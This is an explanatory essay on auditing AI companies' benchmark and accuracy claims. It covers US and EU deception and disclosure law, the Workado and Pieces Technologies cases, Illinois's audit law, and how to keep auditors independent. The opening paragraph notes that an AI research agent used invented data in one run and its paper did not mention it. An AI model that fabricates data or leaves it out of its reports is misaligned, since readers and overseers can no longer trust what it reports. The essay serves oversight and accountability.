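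Even complete logs usually don't reveal intent. In one of Luo and colleagues' runs, the reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's log for using invented data was faster training or prototyping. That explains the choice, but not why the paper failed to mention it. An auditor can usually establish that a company chose the six benchmarks it reported after seeing its scores on all twelve, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. The published finding should therefore describe the selection without claiming an intent to deceive.

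Auditors can also report selectively, for example by checking 40 launch posts and writing only about the two worst, or by trying eight settings and quoting only the lowest score. Goldacre and colleagues avoided this by taking every trial from five named journals over a fixed period. An auditor of AI reports could take every launch post by five named companies in one quarter, register the method beforehand and publish all the results, including those for posts that passed.

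## Legal duties and the position of the auditor

A company can break the law with a performance report even if every figure in it is correct. Whether it does depends on what the report leads readers to believe, and sometimes on whether they read it as customers or investors.

### The net impression of a claim

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the main US ban on deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The statement does not require an intent to deceive, so it may be enough for an auditor to show how a company selected its results without showing why.

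The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable reader takes from "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Fine print may not correct it either. If reasonable readers can understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

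Norvane's claim that "Tern solves nearly four in five real-world software problems" would probably do badly under this test. Many readers would assume that Tern had one try at each problem, when it had five. Norvane could reply that it was writing for programmers, and the FTC does take account of what a specialised audience knows, but even a programmer couldn't tell from that sentence how many tries Tern had.

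Under the FTC's deception test, an omission is not deceptive just because the missing information would have been useful. It depends on what the advertiser claimed. The FTC also generally ignores obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously. But it did not excuse an advertisement that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made grossly exaggerated claims about how well the antenna worked more believable.

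The FTC (1984) also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" needs at least the level of support it claims to have. For other claims, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that publishes without a reasonable basis has broken the rule even if later tests confirm the claim, though the FTC may then decide that a case isn't worth bringing. An auditor should therefore ask Norvane for the evidence it held on launch day, because a test commissioned after a complaint can't substitute for it.

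### Half-truths and silence

US securities law distinguishes more sharply between a misleading statement and silence. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids companies to leave out a material fact if the omission makes their statements to investors misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company does not violate this rule by staying silent if its silence does not make any of its statements misleading.

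Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell 41%. An investor sued, arguing that regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

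The Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a private lawsuit under this rule, even if the company had a duty to disclose the fact. A half-truth can support one. SCOTUSblog quotes the opinion's illustration, in which a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention it and tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert.

Suppose Norvane sells shares to the public and has compared Tern with Plover on twelve benchmarks. Tern won five and lost four. If Norvane publishes nothing about the comparison, investors have no claim under this rule. If it tells them "Tern beat Plover in our tests", that is a half-truth, because it leaves out the four losses. "Tern beat Plover on these five benchmarks" is harder to classify. Law360's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Moab Partners, L.P., et al* reports that the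 justices declined to define a half-truth and left the question to lower courts.

The decision is narrow. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still punish companies that break its disclosure rules, and a separate law makes companies liable for omitting required facts from a registration statement, the document they file before offering shares to the public. Private investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless, which is harder than anything the FTC must prove about an advertisement.

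European consumer law goes further on omissions. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader can mislead by leaving out, hiding or obscuring material information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, if this is likely to change that decision. Courts take the limits of the medium into account, so a short advertisement can include less than a 200-page system card. A trader can also mislead through overall presentation, "even if the information is factually correct". The directive protects consumers, so a hospital or bank that buys an AI system has to rely on other law.

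### Workado's 98.3%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised that it could tell AI text from human text "with 98.3% accuracy", including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces that figure to its source.

Workado had not built or tested the underlying model, which students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and published online. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% from their tests on academic text and advertised it to customers who mostly wrote marketing copy. In the students' tests on a mix of human and AI text from outside academia, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

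The FTC didn't dispute the 98.3% accuracy figure for academic text. Workado was at fault for applying it to other kinds of text and not disclosing the lower results, which were already public. It could have honestly claimed "98.3% accurate on research abstracts, at most 74.5% on other text." Workado also falsely claimed that the model had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

The FTC then blurred its own figures. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC gave "the accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53%, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI texts that the model caught, and accuracy also counts the human texts it left alone. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of AI and human texts, the share of human texts it classified correctly was 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8%. Per 100 texts of each kind, that gives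 roughly the following results:

| Texts | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| 100 written by AI | 53 | 47 |
| 100 written by people | 4 | 96 |

A coin toss would label about 50 of the human texts as AI, and the difference between 50 and 4 would matter a lot to a teacher worried about false accusations. The complaint is more careful, and compares the detector to a coin toss only for someone who wants to know whether it will catch AI-written copy.

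Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and must keep that evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must also post a description of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making such a claim. Had this term applied to the 98.3% claim, readers could have seen that the figure came from research abstracts.

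### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) calls the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive to hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them.

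Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

The state therefore faulted the figure itself, but it announced no corrected rate, so the public can't tell how far off the figure was, if it was wrong at all. Whether or not the figure was accurate, its meaning is unclear, because "severe" could mean any invented fact about a patient or only one that would change the treatment. The press release also doesn't give the unit. If the rate is 1 per 100,000 sentences and a summary has 20 sentences, that is one severe error in every 5,000 summaries, and a busy hospital might produce that many summaries in weeks.

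Establishing a rate this low also takes a lot of checking. If reviewers find no severe errors in n independent summaries, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support "less than 1 per 100,000", they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, without missing any. An auditor should ask how many summaries Pieces checked, who checked them and what they counted as severe. In the Workado case, the students had already answered the equivalent questions in their published results.

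### What the new audit laws and pledges cover

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law, SB 315, applies this duty to companies that develop the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an independent third party for an annual audit from January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

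*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. That law requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, suggests a broader audit. A compliance auditor needs the company's procedures and records, and could finish without recalculating a benchmark score or reading a launch post. If Norvane printed "independently audited" above Tern's 78% because of such an audit, it would create the false net impression that the auditor had checked the score.

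Two California bills introduced in 2025, AB 1405 and SB 813, had not become law by the end of that year. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but would not itself have required developers to be open with them. In its original form, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm.

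The EU's AI Act gives a public authority the strongest access to models and their test results. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or its source code. These powers cover test results but are meant for checking compliance and systemic risk, while consumer law still governs misleading advertising.

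Developers have also made promises that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An audit of internal controls would examine a company's procedures more than its published scores. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer, and Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Both companies can withdraw these pledges. Embedded evaluators could see tests that a developer leaves out of its launch post, but only if their terms of access include those tests.

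### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can block publication

Illinois requires developers to hire their own auditors, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose its client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

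The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered on its own. An AI developer's conduct is also harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. But the remedy would be easy to apply to AI. A state could collect a fee from every large developer, assign auditors itself and have a second team repeat part of each audit.

Paying the auditor independently achieves little if the developer still sets the scope of the audit, because the developer can limit the auditor to the results it chose to publish. The auditor should be free to choose which public claims to examine and to ask for every result relevant to them, including those in the logs.

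The developer will usually want to review the findings before publication, and may have good reason to, since a report can reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. When Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment, METR was at least able to disclose the redactions. An auditor's contract should give it the right to disclose redactions and to publish its conclusion. A government institute could decide which disputed passages are too dangerous to publish, so that the company doesn't make that decision itself.

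### The case for compulsory audits

Under a voluntary system, a developer can decline an audit when it expects a bad result, and readers can't tell whether it declined for that reason or because it lacked time or money. A compulsory audit removes this excuse. It also strengthens the auditor's position, because the auditor no longer needs the developer's invitation.

Cost is the usual objection to audits, and it is a good reason not to audit everybody. A university group with one small model shouldn't have to pay for the same scrutiny as a company with $500 million in revenue, so Illinois's threshold makes sense. For the large developers, checking documents need not be expensive. Goldacre and colleagues needed at most seven hours to check a medical trial. At that rate, checking the 112 model releases that mentioned a benchmark in 2025 would take 784 hours, less than half of one person's working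 year. Launch posts may well take longer because they rarely have a plan to compare with. Rerunning agent benchmarks costs far more, so an auditor could save reruns for the headline claims.

Fines may be too small to make a reluctant company comply. Illinois's penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer covered by the audit duty. A developer with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the fine, although it would then have to explain the violation to customers and investors.

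The more difficult objection to compulsory audits is that an auditor with a list of required documents can tick every box for a company whose headline claim is misleading, and the company can then advertise the result. The risk is greater if a certificate brings legal protection, as under the original SB 813, because developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The FTC's 1984 policy avoids this because approval from an industry's self-regulatory body does not automatically protect a company from prosecution. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to AI audits. They could also require any company that advertises an audit to state the audit's scope beside the claim, for example, "The auditor checked our safety procedures but not the scores on this page."
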